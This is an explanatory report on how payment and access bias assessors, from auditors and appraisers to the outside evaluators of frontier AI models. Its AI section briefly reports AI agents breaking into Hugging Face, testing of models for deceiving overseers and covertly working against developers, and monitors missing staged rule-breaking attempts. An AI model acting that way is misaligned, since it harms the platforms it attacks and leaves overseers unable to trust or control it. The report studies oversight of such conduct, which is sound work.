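Other raters seemed to suspect a bias anyway. They tended to raise their own scores for a company after Deloitte rated it highly, but gave less weight to Deloitte's high ratings when Deloitte also audited the company. An apparent conflict of interest can therefore make an honest rating less useful. In November 2024 the European Union adopted rules that bar ESG raters from auditing companies' accounts. Guo and colleagues suggest that the concern behind this ban may be unwarranted, but their sample is too small to settle this.

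### Home appraisals before and after 2009

A US mortgage lender usually commissions an appraisal to check that a home is worth enough to secure the loan. The buyer, the seller, their agents and any lender that plans to sell the loan all want the sale to go through. A low appraisal can stop it, while a high one causes them no trouble.

Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $300,000 for a home, has $60,000 in cash and wants to borrow the other 80%. Lenders apply that percentage to the price or the appraisal, whichever is lower. If the appraiser values the home at $285,000, the lender will provide only $228,000, and the buyer must find another $12,000 or negotiate a lower price.

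*The Impact of the Home Valuation Code of Conduct* (Ding and Nakamura, 2015) describes a study of loans from 1993 in which only 5% of appraisals were below the agreed price and about 30% matched it exactly. That study covered only approved loans, so it missed sales that a low appraisal had stopped. But Ding and Nakamura's own data include rejected applications, and the share of low appraisals was still only 4% to 6% in 2006 and 2007.

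In 2006 and 2007 the bank Washington Mutual directly pressed eAppraiseIT, a company that arranged appraisals, for higher values and threatened to end its contract. eAppraiseIT responded by drawing up a list of appraisers the bank had approved. A case brought by New York's attorney general led to a new Home Valuation Code of Conduct, which took effect in May 2009.

The code applied to loans that lenders sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy most US mortgages. The lender still chose and paid the appraiser, but its staff who sold loans to borrowers could no longer select them or try to influence the valuation.

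The code didn't cover mortgages that were too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, so Ding and Nakamura used more expensive homes as a comparison group. Among the cheaper homes, 11% of appraisals had been below the agreed price. Over about a year, that share rose by 2.1 percentage points more for the cheaper homes than for the expensive ones. The share of appraisals at least 5% above the price fell by 1.2 points more for the cheaper homes, although this result is only weakly significant.

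The code's true effect was probably larger, because the code also affected the comparison group of more expensive homes. About three-quarters of the mortgages on those homes were small enough for the code to cover. When Ding and Nakamura compared against even more expensive homes, where the share was a little over half, the estimated rise in low appraisals grew to 3.3 points.

More low appraisals don't necessarily mean more accurate ones. House prices had been falling, and appraisers may have become too cautious, as the rating agencies may have after the Dodd-Frank Act. Lenders also became 1.2 percentage points more likely, relative to larger loans, to refuse a mortgage because the home wasn't worth enough.

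Loan defaults provide a better test. In *Appraisal inflation*, Shi and Zhang (2015) studied refinanced mortgages and found that, among loans made after May 2009, those sold to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac defaulted less often than others. This suggests the code made valuations more accurate, though lenders may have tightened other standards at the same time. Ding and Nakamura found that appraisals remained too high on average, perhaps because lenders still chose and paid the appraisers.

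### Building-product certificates and the Grenfell fire

In June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, examined the certificates that builders relied on when choosing materials for the tower's outer walls. Manufacturers paid for these certificates, which had become "a powerful marketing tool".

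The British Board of Agrément (BBA) certified the Arconic cladding panels and a Kingspan insulation product. Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents councils' building inspectors, certified the Kingspan product and another made by Celotex. According to Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for 'systematic dishonesty' by inquiry report*, the BBA accepted misleading wording the manufacturers had proposed. The inquiry criticised the BBA's "ingrained willingness" to accommodate customers and said it had failed to manage the conflict between its commercial interests and the need for rigour. The inquiry also partly blamed LABC for the market's acceptance of the insulation products.

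Payment was one cause, but the inquiry also found that the BBA was incompetent and that manufacturers had used dishonest strategies. The Independent reports that Arconic denies misleading any certification body. The inquiry can't show how common such errors were, because it examined only a few certificates after a disaster and didn't compare them with certificates that manufacturers hadn't paid for.

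The inquiry recommended a single regulator for the construction industry. In *Grenfell report exposes BRE post privatisation failings*, The Construction Index interprets this as a call to replace private certification with state certification. Manufacturers could then no longer choose their certifiers, but this wouldn't guarantee competence. LABC had close ties to local government, and the inquiry still found fault with its work.

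### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

The five markets can't be ranked by the size of the bias, because the studies measured different things and the Grenfell inquiry didn't estimate its size. Comparisons within each market are more useful.

Assessors seem to be more lenient when clients can easily go elsewhere. Bennett and colleagues found that owners of luxury cars were less likely than other owners to switch garages when rivals were nearby, and that nearby rivals had no detectable effect on the pass rate for these cars.

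Bias also tends to be larger when outsiders can't easily check the verdict. When homeowners refinance a mortgage, there is no agreed sale price to compare with the appraisal. Ding and Nakamura cite estimates that appraisals were more than 5% too high for refinancing, compared with about 2% for purchases, though the estimates come from different studies and periods. Li and colleagues found that ESG scores rose less for companies that disclosed more about their record or had more long-term institutional investors, who may watch a company more closely.

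An objective test doesn't prevent bias if the assessor can tamper with it, although a subjective verdict is harder to check. A computer reads a car's fault codes, and Gujarat's auditors were supposed to measure pollution with instruments, yet car inspectors and auditors both produced false results. New York's stricter limit on unset indicators worked because it made cheating harder, without making the test less subjective.

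Bias should also be smaller when errors are discovered quickly, as in Bolton and colleagues' model of reputation. None of these studies tested this by comparing quick and slow discovery in the same market. Many errors may never be discovered. A car that should have failed its test looks like any other car on the road, and an inflated appraisal may go unnoticed unless the borrower defaults. Short and colleagues describe a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012, weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked exits. Without the fire, the error might have gone unnoticed until the next audit or longer.

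Regulators can look for errors themselves, but they may not find many. New York State carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks on its emissions testers in 2010, including at least one at every site. It revoked or suspended the licences of 175 testers, fewer than 2% of the total.

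## Can assessors who mean to be honest still lean towards the payer?

New York's undercover checks can catch a garage that knowingly passes a car that pollutes too much, but an assessor can also favour a client while believing the verdict is right. Psychologists call this motivated judgement, in which people weigh evidence differently when one answer suits them or the side they work for.

Suppose a customer is six months late paying a company $1 million, and the company's managers explain why the money will still come. An auditor who would like to agree may ask whether the explanation is believable, while an accountant working for a potential buyer of the company may ask whether the managers can prove it. Both questions are reasonable, but it is much easier to answer yes to the auditor's. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*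 that conflicts of interest often compromise professionals without their noticing.

### Judging accounts for the company or for an investor

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors at a Big Four firm five made-up cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. In one, a sporting-goods chain had sold $1.28 million of memberships, mostly lifetime ones, and counted all the money as that year's income. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its auditor, while the others read that they were working for an outside investor.

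Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. If the role made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time, so the result is only moderately strong. But the gap appeared even though the auditors had no real client to please. They also had reason to be on their guard, because the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen.

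### Paid to be accurate

The auditors might have known that they were being generous. To test this, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people in Pittsburgh, mostly in their twenties, for another experiment. In groups of four, the participants played the buyer of a company, the seller, and an adviser to each. All four read the same information. The buyer and seller each put a value on the company, and each adviser endorsed their client's figure or suggested changes.

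Each adviser also gave the researchers a private estimate that the client never saw. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and advisers earned an extra $3 if their estimate came within $3 million of that. On average, sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million and buyers' advisers estimated $9.8 million.

The advisers knew that their role had influenced them, but they underestimated how much. Sellers' advisers thought it had raised their estimates by $0.9 million, and buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by $0.1 million. Together, they acknowledged about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap between the two groups' estimates. Advisers could also double their bonus by betting that their estimates were especially accurate, but those who were accurate were no more likely to bet than the others.

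Some advisers received a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and others hoped for up to $10 of future business from the client. The gap between the two sides did not differ significantly across these groups, but with only 56 advisers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. In a further experiment, everyone received a flat fee, and the two sides' private estimates still differed by $5.2 million. Working for one side therefore seems to be enough to bias people, even when their pay does not depend on the outcome.

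Loyalty may not explain the whole gap. Advisers had already seen their client's valuation and may have used it as a starting point, although the side they were on still mattered after the researchers adjusted for this. Some may also have wanted to be consistent with the advice they had just given. Auditors work under similar conditions, since they start from the client's figures and discuss them with its managers. But auditors can also be sued, and accuracy is worth far more than $3 to them.

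### The same offenders, scored for opposite sides

In 20 US states, courts can confine sex offenders after their sentences end if they seem likely to offend again. Prosecutors and defence lawyers often hire their own experts to assess the risk. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the experts' scores depend on which side hires them.

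Researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two scoring tools if they would return for paid work. Each of the 108 who came back believed that one side, either the prosecution or the defence, was paying them to score offenders' files, and received $400. A man posing as that side's lawyer talked to them for 15 minutes. He also hinted at future work, according to *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), a summary of the experiment. The researchers had assigned the sides at random and given everyone the same files.

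Experts using the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised judge traits such as superficial charm, and a score of 30 or more usually signals danger. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that in the three main cases, prosecution experts gave scores about three points higher on average than defence experts. In 29% of all possible pairings of a prosecution expert with a defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher.

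The tool's normal margin of error would produce such a gap in under 3% of pairs. Comparing the 29% with that figure exaggerates the effect, because these experts evidently disagreed more than the margin of error predicts. If their scores were normally distributed, an average gap of three points and a share of 29% imply that about 13% of pairs would have differed this much in the same direction even if the side that hired them had no effect. An increase from 13% to 29% is still large after a 15-minute talk. But not every expert showed the bias, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

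### What random assignment rules out

Earlier studies of real court cases found the same pattern. But Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) point out in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* that lawyers may choose experts who already lean their way.

Experts also choose which side to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Eighteen would take death-penalty cases from the defence but not from the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for any party.

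Studies of auditors and rating agencies have similar problems, since a client can look for an assessor who is already lenient. Murrie and colleagues' experiment randomly assigned experts to sides, so the lawyers' choices and the experts' own preferences can't explain the gap. Differences between cases, or between the documents each side supplied, can't explain it either.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the arrangement caused the bias. Experts may have wanted more work, found the lawyer persuasive or felt part of a team. It also doesn't show whether they knew they were biased. The private estimates that Moore and colleagues collected are better evidence that people can sincerely believe judgements biased in this way.

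Murrie and colleagues also compared two opposing sides, with no neutral group. If both sides moved equally, each was only about 1.5 points from a neutral score. An auditor or rating agency usually has a client on one side only, so that figure, rather than the full gap between the two sides, is the better guide to how far a single client might shift an assessor.

### Does it help to disclose the conflict?

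Disclosure is the most common remedy for conflicts of interest. The idea is that readers who know about a conflict can allow for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this idea in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, using jars of coins.

Some of the 147 students in the experiment were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from a distance and earned more for an accurate guess. The others were advisers, who could examine the jar closely and suggest a value. The researchers paid some advisers for accurate guesses by the estimators and others for high ones. The jars held $18.16 on average, and Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives these results:

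| What advisers earned more for | Did estimators know? | Average advice | Advice minus the adviser's own private estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | Yes | $16.48 | Within $1 |
| High guesses | No | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| High guesses | Yes | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) report in *The Limits of Transparency* that when advisers had a conflict of interest, disclosing it raised their advice by a further $4. Estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for this, so they earned less when the conflict was disclosed than when it wasn't, and the advisers earned more.

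Advisers may have exaggerated more after disclosing their conflict of interest because they expected estimators to discount their advice. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading people who had been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing. Later experiments that Loewenstein and colleagues describe support moral licensing more clearly. Participants judged misleading advice less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict. When the researchers tested how advisers reacted to being discounted, some exaggerated more after disclosure, but a smaller group held back.

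People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a suggestion that was 50% too high or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced their answers. Warning the students that someone had chosen the number to push their answer up or down made no significant difference.

The coin-jar advisers mostly knew they were exaggerating, since their private estimates were much lower than their advice. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how disclosure affects an assessor who sincerely believes a favourable verdict. But readers would still have to guess how much to discount that verdict for bias, and an assessor who was unaware of the bias couldn't tell them.

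### Where disclosure does better or worse

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore obtained similar results when participants estimated the prices of houses in Pittsburgh. In another set of experiments, advisers could gain if the person they advised chose the worse of two prize draws. Among people advised to choose the worse draw, 52% did so when the adviser kept the conflict of interest secret and 81% when the adviser disclosed it. After disclosure, people trusted the advice less, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser and didn't want to imply that the adviser was corrupt. They were less likely to follow the advice if they had time to think, could choose in private or learned of the conflict from someone else.

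This pressure probably matters less for published ratings and audits, because most readers never meet the assessor. Published assessors also have reputations to protect, which the coin-jar advisers did not. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar experiment with 72 people and let clients rate their advisers. Advisers who kept the conflict secret did not give systematically biased advice, apparently because they wanted good ratings. When clients knew about the conflict, advisers favoured the jar that paid them more. The sample was small, but the result suggests that disclosing a conflict can make advice more biased even when advisers have a reputation to protect.

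Field evidence is more mixed. Deck and Tracy cite a 2019 study in which disclosing doctors' financial ties made patients more aware of the ties but did not change their trust in the doctors. They also report that a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions of antidepressants and some other drugs, so disclosure may change what doctors do even if it doesn't change patients' trust.

Professional readers may be better at using disclosures. Investors demanded higher yields when S&P rated a company higher than Egan-Jones did, and other ESG raters gave less weight to Deloitte's high scores for its own audit clients. Independent evidence also helps. In one experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people discounted conflicted advice properly when they also received unbiased advice, but only if they received both at once, knew which was which, and could see that the conflicted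 advice was slanted.

Disclosure also helps researchers. Baghai and Becker's study of Indian rating agencies, for example, relied on disclosures that the regulator required. Knowing who pays the evaluators of AI models would be similarly useful. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers commission and pay for some of these evaluations. But readers couldn't correct a report's findings just by knowing this.

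### Why integrity isn't enough

Professional codes often tell people not to let a conflict of interest influence them, but people can't follow that instruction if they don't notice the influence. Murrie told UVA Health that for years he would have said of his own profession, "We really are unbiased, because we're required to be." In surveys that *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* describes, forensic experts said that willpower and introspection could correct bias, and they saw more bias in their colleagues than in themselves.

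Murrie and Boccaccini sent each expert in their experiment the scores that expert had given, to compare with others'. According to Pacific Standard, public employees thought private practitioners were most at risk of bias, while older and younger experts suspected each other.

Moore and colleagues argue that tougher penalties for fraud have the same limitation. The penalties may deter an auditor who knows the accounts are false, but not one who has come to believe them.

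The size of a bias therefore doesn't show whether an assessor was honest, because an honest assessor may be far off when the evidence is ambiguous and a dishonest one may shade a verdict only slightly to avoid attention. Most of the studies of ratings and company audits lack anything like Gujarat's suspicious cluster of readings just below the legal limit, so they can show that a verdict favoured the client but not that anyone lied.

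### Can expertise, accountability or scoring rules reduce the bias?

The experiments provide little evidence that experienced professionals resist this bias better than students. Neither age nor years of auditing affected the results among the Big Four auditors, and experience made no difference among the forensic experts.

Accountability can help, depending on whom the assessor answers to. Moore and colleagues cite research showing that auditors who feel accountable to the client are more likely to issue a favourable report than those who feel accountable to others in their own firm. This fits Mayhew, Obermire and Hurley's finding that audits improved when auditors worked on investors' behalf.

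Some critics of the psychological account argue that the threat of lawsuits offsets the client's influence on assessors. It may do so partly, but Moore and colleagues reply that the two pressures probably don't cancel out exactly, because the client's influence is immediate while a lawsuit is distant and unlikely.

The evidence for explicit scoring rules is better. The experts in Murrie and colleagues' study also used the Static-99R, which leaves less to judgement than the psychopathy checklist. On this tool, the difference between the two sides was statistically significant in only one of the four cases.

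Experts who score an offender correctly could still mislead the court if bias affects how they explain the score. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey by Chevalier and co-authors of 109 experts who assess sex offenders. Those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour reporting Static-99R scores in ways that made the risk look as low as possible.

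Asking people to reason more systematically seems to help less than giving them set rules for scoring. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child abuse case and a letter from either the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Half had to list the evidence and mark how well each item fitted three competing explanations. People working for the defence put more weight on evidence against the child's account than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer, and the method did not significantly reduce this difference.

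That is weak evidence against the method, because there was little bias for it to remove. The difference in the evidence people stressed was only just statistically significant, and their ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly. Each letter had also pointed out the evidence that suited its sender. But Otzipka and Volbert report that in a similar earlier study, neither asking people to consider both sides nor giving them alternative scenarios reduced the bias.

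A more direct solution is to hide who is paying. Robertson (2011) recommends blinding expert witnesses in this way. A laboratory can test a water sample without knowing which factory it came from, but an auditor who has to question a company's managers will know who the client is.

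## Who pays the evaluators of frontier AI models, and who controls publication?

An evaluator who tests an unreleased AI model has to get it from the developer, so the evaluator will always know who the client is. The developer usually also decides who does the testing and what they may see, and it has some control over what they publish. Direct payment seems to matter less than in credit ratings or auditing, because some of the best-known evaluators take no fee from the companies whose models they test.

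### What outside evaluators do

Before releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), a developer usually has its own staff test the model for dangerous abilities and then test the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, says outside assessments complement both steps. Outsiders can check the company's claims, use methods the company didn't devise, or contribute expertise it lacks. At release, the developer publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, risks and tests.

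OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4, released in 2023. For GPT-5, these groups tested abilities such as working alone for long periods, deceiving overseers and carrying out cyberattacks. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, OpenAI said that outside testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (copies saved during training) and the final candidates for release.

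Tests of an early version of a model can miss abilities that the model gains later. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes a warning about this from the testing of GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit from which the evaluator METR later split off. According to the warning, ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning (further training) before anyone could reliably judge the launched model's risky abilities.

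After release, anyone can test a model through its public interface without asking the developer. But outsiders usually can't see its training data, its raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) or the models the company uses only internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies had approved which non-public information it could disclose.

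Evaluators also investigate incidents. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The two METR employees and the researcher from another nonprofit who investigated had six days in total at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI for copyright infringement.) There was so much material that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A developer can therefore limit what an investigation finds by limiting its time.

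### Developers run most of the tests themselves

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, matched the evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations that ran them and to those organisations' funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. Others ran about 166, or a little over two per system card.

A company that tests its own model has a stronger conflict of interest than an outside evaluator it pays, so the paid evaluator could still be more independent than whoever would otherwise do the test.

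The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' system cards, and some get money from developers whose models they help to test. A small set of foundations, companies and governments provides much of the funding. The study found that funding was significantly more concentrated than it would be if money were spread at random.

A foundation that pays for AI evaluations doesn't have a developer's interest in a favourable result. But if only a few foundations pay for this work, an evaluator that loses the support of one has few others to ask. One foundation's ties to an AI company could also affect several evaluators that it funds.

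The study covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. Its figures omit any test that a developer commissions but leaves out of the system card, so they can't show how often developers suppress unwelcome results. They also don't show how much each test mattered to the decision to release a model.

### Who chooses and who pays

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. They still choose their reviewers, and experts have described this as a threat to independence, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report.

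A developer may also control which of the evaluator's staff take part. The nonprofit Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for each person it sends, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible for people who will see secret research, but they would also let a company exclude a known critic without saying so.

Payment varies more. Statements by METR, Epoch AI and Transluce (in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*), along with press reports such as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, give this picture:

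| Evaluator | Type | Known support and financial interests |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Donations from individuals, foundations and public bodies, with about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. No money from AI companies, though some have given it computing credits |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | No fee for its current work at OpenAI, which covers computing costs, equipment and workspace |
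| Apollo Research | Research organisation | OpenAI supplies models, tools and computing for its current assessment |
| Epoch AI | Research organisation | Charges partners at least what industry consultants would, discloses sponsorship by industry, and holds some AI and chip shares |
| Accenture | Consulting firm | It and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards |
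| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | Public money. It also helps to fund METR |

METR's donations make it easy for it to refuse fees from AI companies. A $1 million contract would equal 1.4% of what METR raised in those six months, but would cover a third of the yearly costs of a small evaluator with a $3 million budget. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate.

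Free computing isn't income for the evaluator's staff, so it gives them less reason to please the developer than a profitable contract would. But testing a large model can be expensive, and an evaluator that relies on a developer's computing credits may have to drop experiments if the credits stop.

Epoch AI holds its shares as part of a diversified portfolio. Bad news about AI could reduce its savings, but a single evaluation is unlikely to move share prices enough to matter. Accenture has a more direct interest. It is large and may not depend on Anthropic financially, but a harsh evaluation could damage a valuable partnership with Anthropic. Audit firms that also sell consulting to their clients are in a similar position.

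Developers also pay outsiders to write tests. Tarantola reported in *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI* that Anthropic offered in July 2024 to fund new benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. Anthropic wanted tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Someone who writes a test doesn't decide whether a particular model passes, so the payment is less likely to bias a verdict. But a company that pays for many of the tests influences which dangers researchers learn to measure.

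### Dependence without a fee

An evaluator that falls out with OpenAI can't get access to OpenAI's unreleased models from anyone else, whereas an auditor that loses a client can look for another. Developers therefore have leverage even over an evaluator that refuses their money, and probably more if its donors support it because it has access that others lack.

The prospect of more access can also work like the promise of future business. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while OpenAI can still decide how much access to give it for the next assessment. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, is in a similar position with Anthropic, which has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication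 rights after the current review.

Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, described seeing outside auditors negotiate with the company for small improvements in access (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Evaluators who have to negotiate for access have a reason to avoid annoying the company, though this doesn't show that any of them softened a finding.

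Funders can have ties to AI companies too. The *AI safety funder bulletin* describes Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as by far the biggest funder in AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In 2022 it recommended about $1.5 million in grants to ARC, when METR was still part of ARC. Holden Karnofsky, who was Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive at the time, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic.

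Such ties could push an evaluator in either direction. A funder with friends at an AI company may dislike harsh findings about that company. But people who fund AI safety usually do so because they think AI is dangerous, and they may be more willing to support an evaluator that finds serious risks. Egan-Jones's subscribers had similarly mixed interests, since some wanted generous ratings and others strict ones.

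Staff also move between evaluators and developers. Balesni worked at Apollo Research before joining OpenAI, and Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR. Evaluators gain staff who know how the companies work, but an evaluator's staff may also be reluctant to offend a company that could later hire them.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR employees had become embedded assessors, outside evaluators with employee-like access inside the company. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious people or competitors. Anthropic therefore lets evaluators see the information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

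The METR team has company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees may share information with the team as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it generally tries to share those details when the stakes justify it. The team must also keep its work from METR's other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

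METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

A company can weaken a report without blocking it. Suppose an evaluator finds that a monitoring system missed 30 of 100 staged attempts by a model to break the rules. If the company removes the numbers and the description of the test, the evaluator can still write that the monitoring is inadequate, but readers can't check the claim or tell how bad the problem is. METR can at least use its right to object to let readers know that something important is missing.

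These terms apply only to the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access, where METR is currently the only evaluator. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is at this level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of one of Anthropic's risk reports. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public.

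Shortly before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought a significant say over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

### OpenAI's terms

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" there too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named four assessors:

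- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. It will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company's intentions and whether the safeguards would detect this.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success at tasks.
- Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception.
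- Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models as they work, will help OpenAI to monitor and debug its training runs.

OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR proposed. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. He also notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

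Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more as it goes along, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR report, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

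Under this rule, an employee who wants to report a problem without the company knowing can't speak freely to Apollo in private. Yet an unplanned conversation may be the best way for an outsider to learn what to look for.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an employee says that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. If Apollo can verify this from the system's records, it can publish it. If it can't, and OpenAI won't confirm the claim, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined a request for confirmation and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from false rumours, but Apollo may have to leave out true information.

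Apollo and Transluce write their own reports, but OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential information. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce's agreement covers intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could include nearly everything an embedded assessor learns and is much broader than the categories Anthropic describes. Both evaluators can say publicly how redactions affected their conclusions.

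Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results about such models. If the internal model deceived its users more often than the released ones, the public report would leave that out. But the unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will see them. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee.

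OpenAI can also request delays to publication. The principles for outside assessments that it published in September included time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Computer security researchers commonly allow such a delay because an account of an unfixed flaw can help attackers. That reason is weaker for a finding that a company's tests are poor or that it ignored a warning. A delay could also hold back the finding until after the model is released, too late for the public to use it to argue against the release.

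### Rules on conflicts of interest

In its October post, Anthropic says it expects independent evaluators not to own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Financial independence is fairly easy to check, but operational independence is harder to define for people who work in the developer's offices, use its computers and need its permission to stay.

OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include disclosure of conflicts and "cool off periods". Such periods usually require someone to wait before moving between an assessor and the company it assessed, which makes it harder for the company to reward leniency with a job.

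Evaluators have also begun to set common standards. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, which sets out the minimum conditions under which evaluators should operate, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a similar disclosure, a checklist on which evaluators report, among other things, who they are, what resources they had access to and how they protected the integrity of the process.

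Transluce has also promised to report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions, so a refusal would at least be public. Credit rating agencies and company auditors don't usually disclose which documents their clients refused to show them.

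## Have AI evaluators with lab funding published milder findings?

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison between AI evaluators that take developers' money and evaluators that don't. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* identifies who paid for the tests in system cards, but not how harsh the results were. The direct evidence consists of individual cases, which can show that an evaluator that depends on a lab sometimes criticises it, but not how often evaluators hold back.

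As with credit ratings, outsiders and evaluators with access may reach different verdicts only because they saw different information. In a LessWrong post about outside risk assessment, Buck Shlegeris of the nonprofit Redwood Research writes that AI Lab Watch, which scores AI companies on safety, initially gave Google a poor mark for security because Google had disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind then found the scores less credible.

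### Critical reports from evaluators who need access

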